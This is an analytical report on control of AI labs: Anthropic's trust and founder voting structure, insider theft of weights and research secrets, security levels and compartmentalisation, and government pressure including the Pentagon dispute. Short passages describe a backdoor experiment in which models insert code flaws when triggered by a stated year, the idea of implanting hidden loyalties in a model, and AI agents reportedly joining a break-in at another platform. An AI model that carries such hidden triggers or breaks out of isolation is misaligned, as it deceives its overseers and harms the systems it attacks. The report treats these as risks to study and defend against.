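The defence is weaker when the founders disagree. Lichtenberg reports that if no majority of them agrees on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. Seven founders voting yes or no can't tie, but six can. An attacker who had already won over most Class A votes would then need only three founders, enough to force a tie, instead of four.

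The founders' control ends once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then the remaining founders keep the full 50.1%, so if only three were left, two of them could direct it. If, as assumed earlier, an attacker has an independent 10% chance of capturing each member, the chance of capturing a majority rises from 0.27% with seven founders to 2.8% with three. The real figures could be much higher, because the founders share an employer and two of them are siblings. Anthropic could have avoided some of this risk by reducing the LLC's votes as founders left, or by requiring the last three members to agree unanimously.

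Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. KSL notes that large American companies have mostly moved the other way, to electing every director each year. The staggered terms would slow an attempt to take over the seats that ordinary shareholders elect, but those seats would still be a minority of the board. The Trust's share does not expire, so a buyer who wanted the whole board would still have to deal with the trustees.

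### Who has to agree

According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the board had seven seats at the beginning of October 2026. The Trust elects four directors, and ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. Holders of voting preferred shares, which investors receive in private funding rounds, had elected Yasmin Razavi. After the listing, the Class F share will determine who fills the seats that the Trust doesn't control.

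The Trust can replace its own directors without anyone else's permission. The founders can't replace those directors, because the Class F vote doesn't count in their elections. Four founders can replace any of the other directors, even if every public shareholder objects. Ordinary investors therefore can't remove any director by themselves unless the founders deadlock.

The founders' 50.1% protects Amodei from investors but not from the Trust, because the board decides whether to dismiss him as chief executive. If the Trust fills all four of its seats, its directors can dismiss him even if all seven founders want him to stay. He could remain in the Founder LLC, and the founders could keep electing him as a director, but their votes wouldn't give him his job back.

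However, one of the Trust's seats was empty. Jay Kreps had resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. So on most questions Amodei's side could win a tied vote, even though the Trust had the right to appoint a majority. He would presumably have a conflict in a vote on his own dismissal, but the three Trust-chosen directors would probably still have needed a fourth vote to remove him. loops urged the trustees to fill the seat.

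To acquire the whole company, a buyer would need the approval of a majority of the directors and then a majority of the shareholders' votes. With a full board, that means at least one director whom the Trust chose, as well as four founders. Requiring enough votes from each group is considerably safer than letting either group decide alone. An attacker who captured the entire Founder LLC could elect three directors but still couldn't complete a merger.

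Anthropic also has a safeguard in case the Trust itself falls into the wrong hands. According to KSL, directors would still have to follow the "provisions relating to our public benefit purpose" if someone who didn't share the mission obtained the Class T share. This protection is weak because the purpose is broad and, as Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* notes, directors may still weigh it against profit. Directors hostile to the mission could probably describe many decisions as responsible.

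### Can anyone override the Trust?

Different accounts of this contradict each other, partly because they describe different documents at different dates.

When Anthropic introduced the Trust in 2023, it said that a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The following year, *Anthropic’s Certificate of Incorporation* examined the company's founding document and found that this would be difficult. Shareholders needed either 85% of all votes, excluding the Trust's own, or a set of separate majorities, including 75% of the votes held by most preferred investors. At least 75% of the directors also had to agree. On a board of seven that means six, so if the Trust had appointed four directors, at least three of them would have had to vote to weaken the Trust.

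Anthropic later amended the document. loops read the version in force in early October 2026 and found no provision that would let other shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary one required the consent of the Trust and supermajorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any override must be in the Trust's own agreement, which Anthropic had not published. This is compatible with what Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino in June, which was that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust and remove the directors it had appointed.

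The cover page of Anthropic's prospectus states that the Trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the company's directors, and that employees' Class E shares vote only on limited matters. Before the filing, Business Standard had described the employees' role as breaking ties on some corporate issues. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes it as a vote on specified protections. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, went through the whole filing and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them.

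If Mowshowitz is right, the founders and their staff can together override the Trust, though the founders can't do so alone. Public investors can't override it in a general vote, because they never hold more than 49.9% of the votes. Even if the older supermajority rule survives, the founders could block its use in any vote that counts all shareholders together. The power to remove the trustees' protection would then have passed from investors to insiders.

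The employees' value as a safeguard depends on their independence from the founders. Founders couldn't quietly bribe several thousand people, and a campaign to win their votes would give the trustees some warning. But the founders run the company that employs them. In 2023 almost all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave after its directors dismissed Altman. Employees with valuable shares may also resent a Trust that delays a lucrative product. The founders and staff could easily be compromised together, by the same loyalty or the same fear of losing to a competitor.

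### The trustees' reasons, record and critics

The law normally leaves shareholders to choose the directors of a public benefit corporation. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which a Yale law professor wrote with Anthropic's lawyers, treats this as a gap and presents the Class T share as the remedy. The share would let the Trust's trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors, eventually a majority.

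Anthropic justifies the founders' votes differently, calling the seven "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Wise responded that public shareholders will have to take this on faith, since they can't change it. The founders built the company and may well understand its risks better than an activist would. That is a reason to trust their judgement now, but a weaker reason to let the last three founders keep all of the votes.

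The trustees' main visible work has been choosing directors. loops lists Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and former Trump White House official Chris Liddell, though it inferred by elimination that the Trust had picked Liddell. KSL reports that Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. The Trust also has a right to advance notice of certain events, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the company's shares. The directors it chose could then try to stop them. But Popular AI notes that neither the Trust nor its trustees have authority over daily management or strategy, so they can't refuse to release a model themselves.

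Mowshowitz complains that the Trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. The other trustees in October were Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. A fifth seat was empty. None of them is known mainly for AI safety work, so they may depend on Anthropic's staff to tell them when something technical has gone wrong.

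Their backgrounds also make Bernanke and Stubbs less likely to accept the same bad arguments as the founders. A Trust full of AI safety researchers would share friends, beliefs and perhaps former employers with the founders, so both groups might make the same mistake. Ngo's advice to care about competence as well as concern about AI risk supports appointing people like Bernanke and Stubbs, provided they can get independent technical advice.

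Criticism of the Trust's secrecy is harder to answer. In October, loops called on Anthropic to publish the Trust's agreement, along with a separate voting agreement that might oblige the trustees to appoint directors in particular ways. Anthropic says that trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. If the rules for removing trustees are private, people outside the company can't judge whether the trustees are accountable to anyone. Keeping attackers out doesn't obviously require this secrecy, since knowing how directors are elected wouldn't help a spy much.

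A Nasdaq listing also reduces accountability. Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the Trust elects most of the board, so Anthropic doesn't need an independent committee to nominate directors. KSL reports that Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The trustees still choose most directors, but an executive whom the board should supervise will help select the candidates.

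### What happened at Ben & Jerry's

Critics of the Trust usually worry that shareholders or founders could override it. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, which Gioino describes, Fried and Idan Reiter worry more about guardians whom nobody can override. They find only three companies in which people appointed to protect a mission can overrule investors: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

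Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000 and agreed that independent directors, who chose their own successors, could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, over Unilever's objections, the directors announced that they wouldn't renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states together sold almost $1 billion in pension fund holdings. Unilever's shares fell 8% in the first week and more than a fifth over six months, a loss of $20 billion to $26 billion.

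In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent. Unilever later separated its ice cream business from the rest of the group. Fried and Reiter conclude that the guardians hurt investors and defeated their own purpose. They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the board dismissed Altman, but he soon returned and the directors most concerned about safety lost their seats.

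The fall in Unilever's share price is poor evidence of how much the guardians cost the company. In the week of the announcement, Unilever also warned investors that rising costs would squeeze its profits, and early in 2022 it upset them with a failed attempt to buy GlaxoSmithKline's consumer business. The boycott probably did some damage too.

Fried thinks the guardians went too far because they had no reason to fear removal, which suggests that guardians should be easier to remove. But Unilever beat them because it could still sign a contract with the Israeli company. Guardians who had controlled that right might have got their way, so the case could also suggest that guardians should have more power. Three companies are too few to decide between these readings.

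Fried prefers Anthropic's Trust to OpenAI's nonprofit because, when he spoke in June, Anthropic's investors could remove the trustees. He calls this power a "kill switch" and expects trustees who fear it to back down before anyone needs to use it. Critics of the Trust had treated the same provision as a defect, since an activist might buy enough shares to use it. The trade-off is real, because a power to remove bad trustees also gives whoever controls it a way to take over.

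Fried's argument needs revising under the October structure, because if founders and employees hold the switch, the trustees have less reason to fear Wall Street and more reason to fear the executives whom their directors supervise. This protects well against a hostile investor but is much less useful if the trustees are meant to restrain the founders. Fried also warned that needing the Trust's agreement could slow down a business in a fast-moving field, and that the arrangement might need 10 or 15 years of success before anyone copied it. Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati left OpenAI and started their own AI companies without guardians.

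### How founder control ages

There is more evidence on ordinary dual-class companies. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Among the technology companies, 15 of 31 did. Ritter's figures since 1980 also show that, three years after listing, technology companies with dual-class shares were on average about 19 percentage points ahead of similar stocks, and those with a single class were 2.4 points behind.

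Those results favour founder control in young companies, but they don't prove that it caused the success. Founders with an outstanding business can demand extra votes more easily than founders with a mediocre one, so the quality of the business may explain both the votes and the success. Three years is also a short time to judge an arrangement that could last for decades.

In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that American dual-class companies began with higher valuations than similar single-class ones but tended to lose the advantage within six to nine years of listing. In 2018 Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, compared dual-class companies with and without sunset clauses, which end a special power on a set date or event unless somebody renews it. Seven or more years after listing,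 companies whose founders could keep their votes forever traded at a significant discount to those with sunset clauses.

A common explanation is that founders keep their votes after their particular talents have become less useful and their financial stake has shrunk. As founders sell shares, they bear less of the cost of their mistakes. Anthropic's founders would reach that position very quickly. Together they own roughly 10% of the company, and they would own about 2% after the promised donations. A decision that cost shareholders $10 billion would then cost all seven founders together about $200 million.

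For someone who cares about the mission, that gap may be an advantage, because the founders could give up profit for safety without ruining themselves. The studies measure what shares are worth to investors and can't show whether a company kept a promise to the public. But they give some reason to worry about any leader nobody can replace, since a founder who has lost touch with the business may also have lost touch with its dangers.

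Anthropic's sunset clause is triggered by founders leaving, not by a fixed date. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents American pension funds and other large shareholders, asks companies to end unequal voting within seven years of listing. A fixed date would force the founders to make their case again to people who could refuse, but a patient attacker would also know exactly when to start buying. If the most important decisions about AI come within a few years, both kinds of clause would take effect too late to influence them.

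### Protecting the company and protecting its mission

Investors can also influence a lab without votes. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and about $800 billion in commitments to pay for computing power, and will need still more. If investors dislike the founders' decisions, they can refuse to buy new shares or sell the ones they have. A lower share price makes it harder to raise money and to keep employees whose pay depends on it. Amazon and Google, whose shares carry no ordinary votes, also supply Anthropic with computing power, and the founders' voting control would not stop them from raising their prices.

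Competition can influence founders even without pressure from shareholders. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic plays down how much it would sacrifice for safety and claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to speed up its own AI research. He also concludes that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. If he is right, a founder fully protected from activist investors could still release a dangerous model, for much the same reason that an activist would want it released.

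Founder voting control protects against a model's release only if the founders oppose it. They can then outvote public shareholders who want to release the model against the wishes of the founders and the Trust's directors. But if four founders want to release it and the Trust's directors object, the 50.1% is no protection. The Trust can then stop the founders only if it has filled its seats, its directors are willing to confront Amodei, and the employees don't help the founders overrule it.

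Conversely, the founders might want to hold a model back while the Trust's directors, who have spent their careers running large organisations, think the delay is a mistake. The directors could replace Amodei with someone more willing to release it, and the founders' majority of the shareholder vote would not stop them.

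## Spies, recruited staff and stolen models, and restricting access as a defence

Voting control doesn't stop infiltrators, who need access instead of shares. The kind of access they need depends on what they are after.

### What an infiltrator wants

Model weights are the most obvious target. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model immediately and train away its safety behaviour. But the weights of the largest models can take up terabytes, so a thief needs access to the servers that hold them and a way to move a lot of data unnoticed. If the lab limits the outgoing connection to one megabyte per second, a two-terabyte file takes 23 days to transfer.

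Secrets about how to build models can be much smaller. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Some of these methods can be explained in a short conversation. Experts at the study's workshop thought that even an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. The recipient still needs chips, data and good engineers to use such an idea, but can then apply it to every model they build.

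An infiltrator who wants to alter a model needs permission to change things such as its training data or code, but doesn't have to take anything out of the lab. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic trained models to insert security flaws into code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, but not when it gave 2023. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. An infiltrator might use similar methods to give a model a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group.

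Sabotage may become more tempting as labs use AI to automate their own research. Thiergart (2025) argued in *Security* that a lab sabotaged at that point might never catch up with its rivals. She co-leads a task force preparing American labs for attacks by the most capable states.

### Five levels of security

RAND (2024), an American research organisation, set out five levels of protection for model weights after interviewing 32 experts. It matched each level to an attacker with a certain budget and staff:

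| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Attacker's resources | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Login with more than a password |
| 2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | Several people approve sensitive access |
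| 4 | Routine operations by leading states | 100 people, one year, $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, vetting of investors |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Isolated networks, eight independent layers of security |

Insiders appear only at level 3, and they may need only a tiny budget because they already have access. Level 4 includes vetting investors, which connects this threat to the takeovers discussed earlier. A state can buy a stake that looks innocent and later use it to demand access.

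Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. A partial solution is to let researchers use the weights through software that makes copying difficult, so they can run experiments without handling the file.

In mid-2024, RAND considered security level 5 (SL5) impossible with the technology then available. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* has since set out a first version of the requirements, but a lab still has to build something that meets them.

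Labs seldom say which RAND level they have reached. In May 2025 Anthropic announced protections that included two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing data. It expected these to stop most criminal groups and corporate spies, but made no such claim about sophisticated insiders or states that single the company out. In its safety framework, Google DeepMind recommended RAND levels as targets for future models with dangerous abilities, but did not claim to have met them. Thiergart informally estimated, also in May 2025, that most leading labs were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with some much further behind. Those statements are more than a year old, and the models have become far more valuable since.

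### Cases that became public

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he began stealing files three years later, while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), the stolen information described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models. Ding's job gave him access to much of this information.

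A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California said he had acted for the benefit of the People's Republic of China, in *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out all seven espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding meant to help China's government or knew that he would. The judge upheld the seven trade-secret convictions but called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

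Ding could have received ten years in prison for each remaining count. He was sentenced to one day less than a year, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He is appealing, but the State Department has already sanctioned his business network, MLex reports in *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The sanctions cover five Chinese entities, according to Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*.

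The Ding case is evidence that insiders steal from AI companies. It is weaker evidence that foreign governments send them, so a leader who cites it to justify emergency powers would be claiming more than the court did.

Labs have also sued people who left for competitors. In August 2025 xAI accused a former engineer, Xuechen Li, of copying confidential files about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI, and a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI there. xAI then sued OpenAI. A judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026 because xAI had not shown misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to file a new version. Companies have commercial reasons to bring such cases, and their accusations are not court findings.

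An outsider can sometimes learn a lab's secrets without getting access to its model weights. The *New York Times* reported in 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and read employees' discussions of the company's technology, but had not got into the systems where it builds its models. OpenAI's executives told the staff and the board, but not the public.

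Meta and the French company Mistral have lost control of model weights. Meta gave an early language model to approved researchers in 2023, and somebody posted it online within about a week. Mistral blamed an employee of a customer with early access for a similar leak the following year. Both companies had already given the weights to outsiders, so keeping fewer copies would probably have helped more than watching their own staff.

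Public cases like these probably overrepresent careless thieves. A skilled spy may never appear in a court record, so the small number of convictions is weak evidence of how many infiltrators there are.

### Need-to-know restrictions, step by step

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapt RAND's five security levels to research secrets and illustrate them with an invented lab. One team at the lab has found a training recipe that uses far less computing power than competitors' methods. Dr Chen, who works on another team, is deciding which training data to collect next and needs to know how the data affect the recipe's efficiency.

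Without access restrictions, a colleague might paste the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen might download it to her laptop. An attacker could then get the recipe through any channel member's account.

At level 2, Chen can't open the other team's files. She asks her manager, who asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary of how efficiency varies with the data. Chen can do her job without learning the recipe, but it stays secret from her only if the managers are disciplined about what they share.

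At level 3, the lab puts each team's secrets into a compartment with a codename, and software admits only the people on that compartment's list. If another team asks about the recipe, someone with access to it writes a summary that leaves out the techniques. The system logs the transfer and raises an alert if the two compartments have never exchanged anything before. A spy who asked one team after another for summaries would therefore leave a record.

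At level 4, two people must approve the transfer. Each compartment has its own encryption keys, so an attacker who controls every server in Chen's compartment still can't read the recipe. The summary carries a mark that identifies Chen as its recipient, so if her copy turns up at a competitor, the lab can trace it to her.

At level 5, Chen doesn't know who works on the recipe. She sends her question through an administrator. Two researchers write the answer in an isolated building, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to her compartment on a storage device.

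Chen loses access at almost every step, but everyone who had a vote keeps it. A lab can therefore adopt need-to-know restrictions without centralising its decisions, although people often propose the two together.

Restrictions on people's access can also fail if the software they use isn't restricted in the same way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an AI coding assistant with access to all of a lab's code might suggest code from a compartment the user isn't allowed to access.

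### Two-person approval

Need-to-know restrictions leave each remaining person able to act alone. Two-person approval removes that ability for the most sensitive actions. For model weights it could work like this:

1. An engineer asks to run a particular job on the weights and explains why.
2. The system refuses to start until a second authorised person has read the request and agreed.
3. Access opens for that job only, through software that makes copying difficult, and then expires.
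4. The system records the request and the approval in a log that neither person can edit.

This is a threshold rule with *k* = 2. Introducing it divides a power that one person used to hold, which is the opposite of giving a trusted leader the final word.

A two-person rule fails if both people are compromised, or if the second approves everything without reading it. Two spies among 50 authorised engineers could approve each other's requests if they could choose their own approvers, so the lab should assign approvers, preferably from another team. The same rule should apply to the people who maintain the approval software, since one of them could otherwise switch it off.

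Leaders should need a second approval too. A chief executive who can skip it is a single point of failure, however carefully the lab watches its engineers. Senior people may resent having to ask, but an exempt account would be especially useful to an attacker.

### OpenAI's rules in 2025

The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had tightened internal access. Under a policy called "information tenting", employees could see sensitive algorithms and new products only if the company had admitted them to the project. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model, staff could discuss it in shared offices only with others admitted to the project. The company also kept some of its technology on offline computers, scanned fingerprints at the doors of certain rooms, and blocked outside connections unless somebody had approved them.

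OpenAI reportedly made the changes because it feared foreign spying. It had begun them before the Chinese company DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025, and sped them up afterwards. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers.

That accusation is an odd reason for tenting, because a distiller can collect answers as an ordinary customer, and hiding projects from employees would not prevent that. Monitoring customers' accounts would help more. The new rules make more sense as a defence against people like Ding, and they may also have made it harder for rivals to learn OpenAI's plans by hiring its staff.

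### What excluded staff cannot do

Employees who can't see a project can't object to it, report it or check whether it is safe. Suppose 20 people are training a model that no one else at the lab can see, and they decide to skip a test because a competitor is about to release something similar. Other employees still have the right to complain, but they have no way of knowing about the skipped test, and the 20 who do know want to finish.

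Need-to-know restrictions can therefore concentrate influence even when they don't change formal authority. Those at the top may be the only people who know what every compartment is doing, which makes it hard for anyone else to argue with them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce whistleblower protection at level 2, alongside the first need-to-know rules. This is sensible, but those rules also limit what a whistleblower can see and therefore report.

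If a lab let a few safety reviewers look into every compartment, they would be the best people for a spy to recruit. At level 5, the strictest security level, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, so no employee could compare what one secret team promised with what another built. Putting a separate reviewer in each compartment would avoid some of this conflict between security and oversight, and the embedded outside evaluators discussed later might too.

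Strict compartments also slow research down. Safety researchers often need to probe a lab's newest model, run an unexpected experiment and show the result to someone on another team, and compartments make all of this harder. Thiergart thought that the extreme separation used in secret government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether strict measures were worth the drawbacks, though neither side denied the drawbacks or the danger.

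### The spies at Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, divided information into compartments. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know everything their job required and nothing else. More than 100,000 people worked on the project at its peak, and most learned what they had been making from the news about Hiroshima.

Two physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bombs, still gave some of its most important secrets to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee who had come with a British team, handed a courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. Theodore Hall, who had arrived from Harvard at 18, began passing information about the same design in late 1944. Neither knew about the other, so Soviet scientists could compare two independent reports. The first Soviet bomb, which exploded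 in August 1949, was close to a copy of that design.

Los Alamos was where Groves enforced compartments least, so the cases of Fuchs and Hall don't prove that compartments are useless. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that physicists couldn't design a bomb without talking to each other, and held regular meetings at which scientists discussed the whole problem. Compartments probably kept the design from most of the workforce, any of whom might have leaked it, but they did much less to prevent leaks by the people who had to know it. Two-person approval wouldn't have stopped Fuchs or Hall from talking either, since it protects files and equipment but not what people remember.

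Compartments also didn't reveal who the spies were. American codebreakers identified both men years later from Soviet messages. Fuchs confessed in 1950 and went to prison, but nobody charged Hall, and the public didn't learn about him until the 1990s.

The secrecy also created a danger. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a colleague, Emilio Segrè, visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge and found workers storing the material in a way that could have started a nuclear chain reaction. Nobody had told them what it was for. Feynman went there to explain the risk, and the staff redesigned their procedures once they understood it.

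People who did understand the project could object to it. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists in Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering public terms of surrender. Most of the workforce couldn't have signed it, because they didn't know there was a bomb. The petition went up through Groves's office and never reached Truman. A lab that wants informed objections therefore has to let people see the work and give them a way to object that doesn't go through the person they are objecting to.

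### Suspicion by nationality

At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would limit certain secrets to security-cleared staff from a single country, such as the United States, and would not routinely share them with foreign employees. Such a rule would have kept Fuchs out of Los Alamos, along with many of the refugees who made the bomb possible, but it would have let in Hall, who was born in New York.

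The rule would place a heavy burden on AI labs. Thiergart said that an extremely high proportion of their technical staff are not US citizens, that the labs can't replace them, and that official clearance is too slow for the industry. She recommended new checks that would let in anyone who wants to help and can pass them.

Restricting access for everybody may also protect secrets better than excluding one group. Suppose 300 of a lab's 1,000 employees come from a rival country and each has a 0.5% chance of being a spy, compared with 0.1% for everyone else. Barring all 300 lowers the chance that at least one spy has access to the secrets from 89% to 50%. Limiting access to 50 people with the same mix of nationalities lowers it to about 10%. The risks are invented, but even a fivefold difference between the groups matters less here than the number of people with access.

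Suspicion can drive away loyal people too. In 2018 the US Justice Department started the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that led to several failed prosecutions of academics. The department ended it in 2022, acknowledging that many people saw it as biased. A survey of about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent, published in 2023, found that 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had felt pressure to leave the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, and university staff may differ from engineers at AI labs. But a company's language can have a similar effect. Yao Shunyu, a researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, wrote that Anthropic's hostile statements about China accounted for roughly 40% of his decision.

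Fear of prejudice can also make a real threat harder to discuss. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, had written a memo arguing that the company's defences against foreign theft were inadequate. He said the human resources department called his worry about Chinese espionage racist. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal. A lab that applied the same access rules to every employee could discuss espionage without accusing any group of staff.

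AI agents can now be insiders too, and passport and background checks don't help against them. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that about 700 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had taken part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Labs therefore have to restrict and monitor their agents' access, as they do with their staff.

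## Pressure and seizure by governments

A government can redirect a lab without recruiting its engineers or buying its shares. It is often both the lab's customer and its regulator, and can use either position to demand changes. Most of this pressure doesn't have to go through shareholders, so founder voting control doesn't help against it.

| Means | What the government does | What founders' votes can do |
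|---|---|---|
| Share purchase | Buys a stake in the lab | Outvote it |
| Contracts | Offers or withdraws business to get different terms | Stop investors from replacing leaders who turn down the money |
| Blacklisting | Bars its agencies, and sometimes its suppliers, from dealing with the lab | The same, but they can't bring back lost customers |
| Export controls | Forbids the lab to give foreigners access to a model | Nothing |
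| Compulsory orders | Makes the lab accept a contract, or directs scarce computing power elsewhere | Nothing |
| Outright takeover | Seizes the company's property or management | Nothing |

A government can also demand special voting rights in return for something it controls. In June 2025 the United States let Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel only after the companies gave the American government a "golden share", with a veto over decisions such as closing plants. Founders who badly needed an official approval might have to hand over a similar share, however many votes they held.

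The main American law on compulsory orders is the Defense Production Act of 1950. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains that it lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities, and compel companies to accept contracts for national defence. Without taking ownership of any private lab, a president might use it to direct so much computing power to a state project that private labs could no longer train large models. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work, especially if Congress and the courts had not approved it.

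Courts can undo an outright takeover, but perhaps not soon enough. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Within eight weeks the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so, and the owners got their mills back. A government that held an AI lab for eight weeks could copy the model weights and keep the copy after returning the lab.

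### Two limits on military use

Until 2026 the Pentagon was a satisfied customer of Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let the military use its Claude models for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

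That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In emails to Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

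On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats conflicted, because Hegseth would be treating Anthropic as too dangerous to deal with in one case and as essential in the other.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the transition. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power, also sell cloud services to the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's order would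 have made them choose between Anthropic and the military.

The Pentagon's formal letter reached Anthropic on 4 March. That same morning Michael had emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and written that the two sides were "very close".

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had used two separate statutes, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its appeal brief, so the company sued in two courts on 9 March.

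In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, she cancelled one of the two designations, as well as the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and the steps other agencies had taken to carry out Trump's order.

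In Washington, a federal appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with military purchasing during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing authorised work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the law's definition of a supply chain risk.

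The two rulings differ partly because they concern different statutes, but they also give different weight to the same fear. Judge Lin relied on undisputed evidence that Anthropic can't see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon is running it. Katsas's worry about Claude's design could also apply to the next version, which Anthropic might train to refuse certain tasks. The Pentagon tests each version first, but the 2024 experiment with hidden security flaws suggests tests can miss behaviour that appears only under particular conditions. Any AI supplier could hide such behaviour, so the government needed a reason to distrust Anthropic more than its competitors. Judge Lin thought the government had offered little beyond the company's criticism of the Pentagon.

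Critics of the September ruling worry about its effect on other companies. The technology trade association CCIA argues in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Frazier says in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

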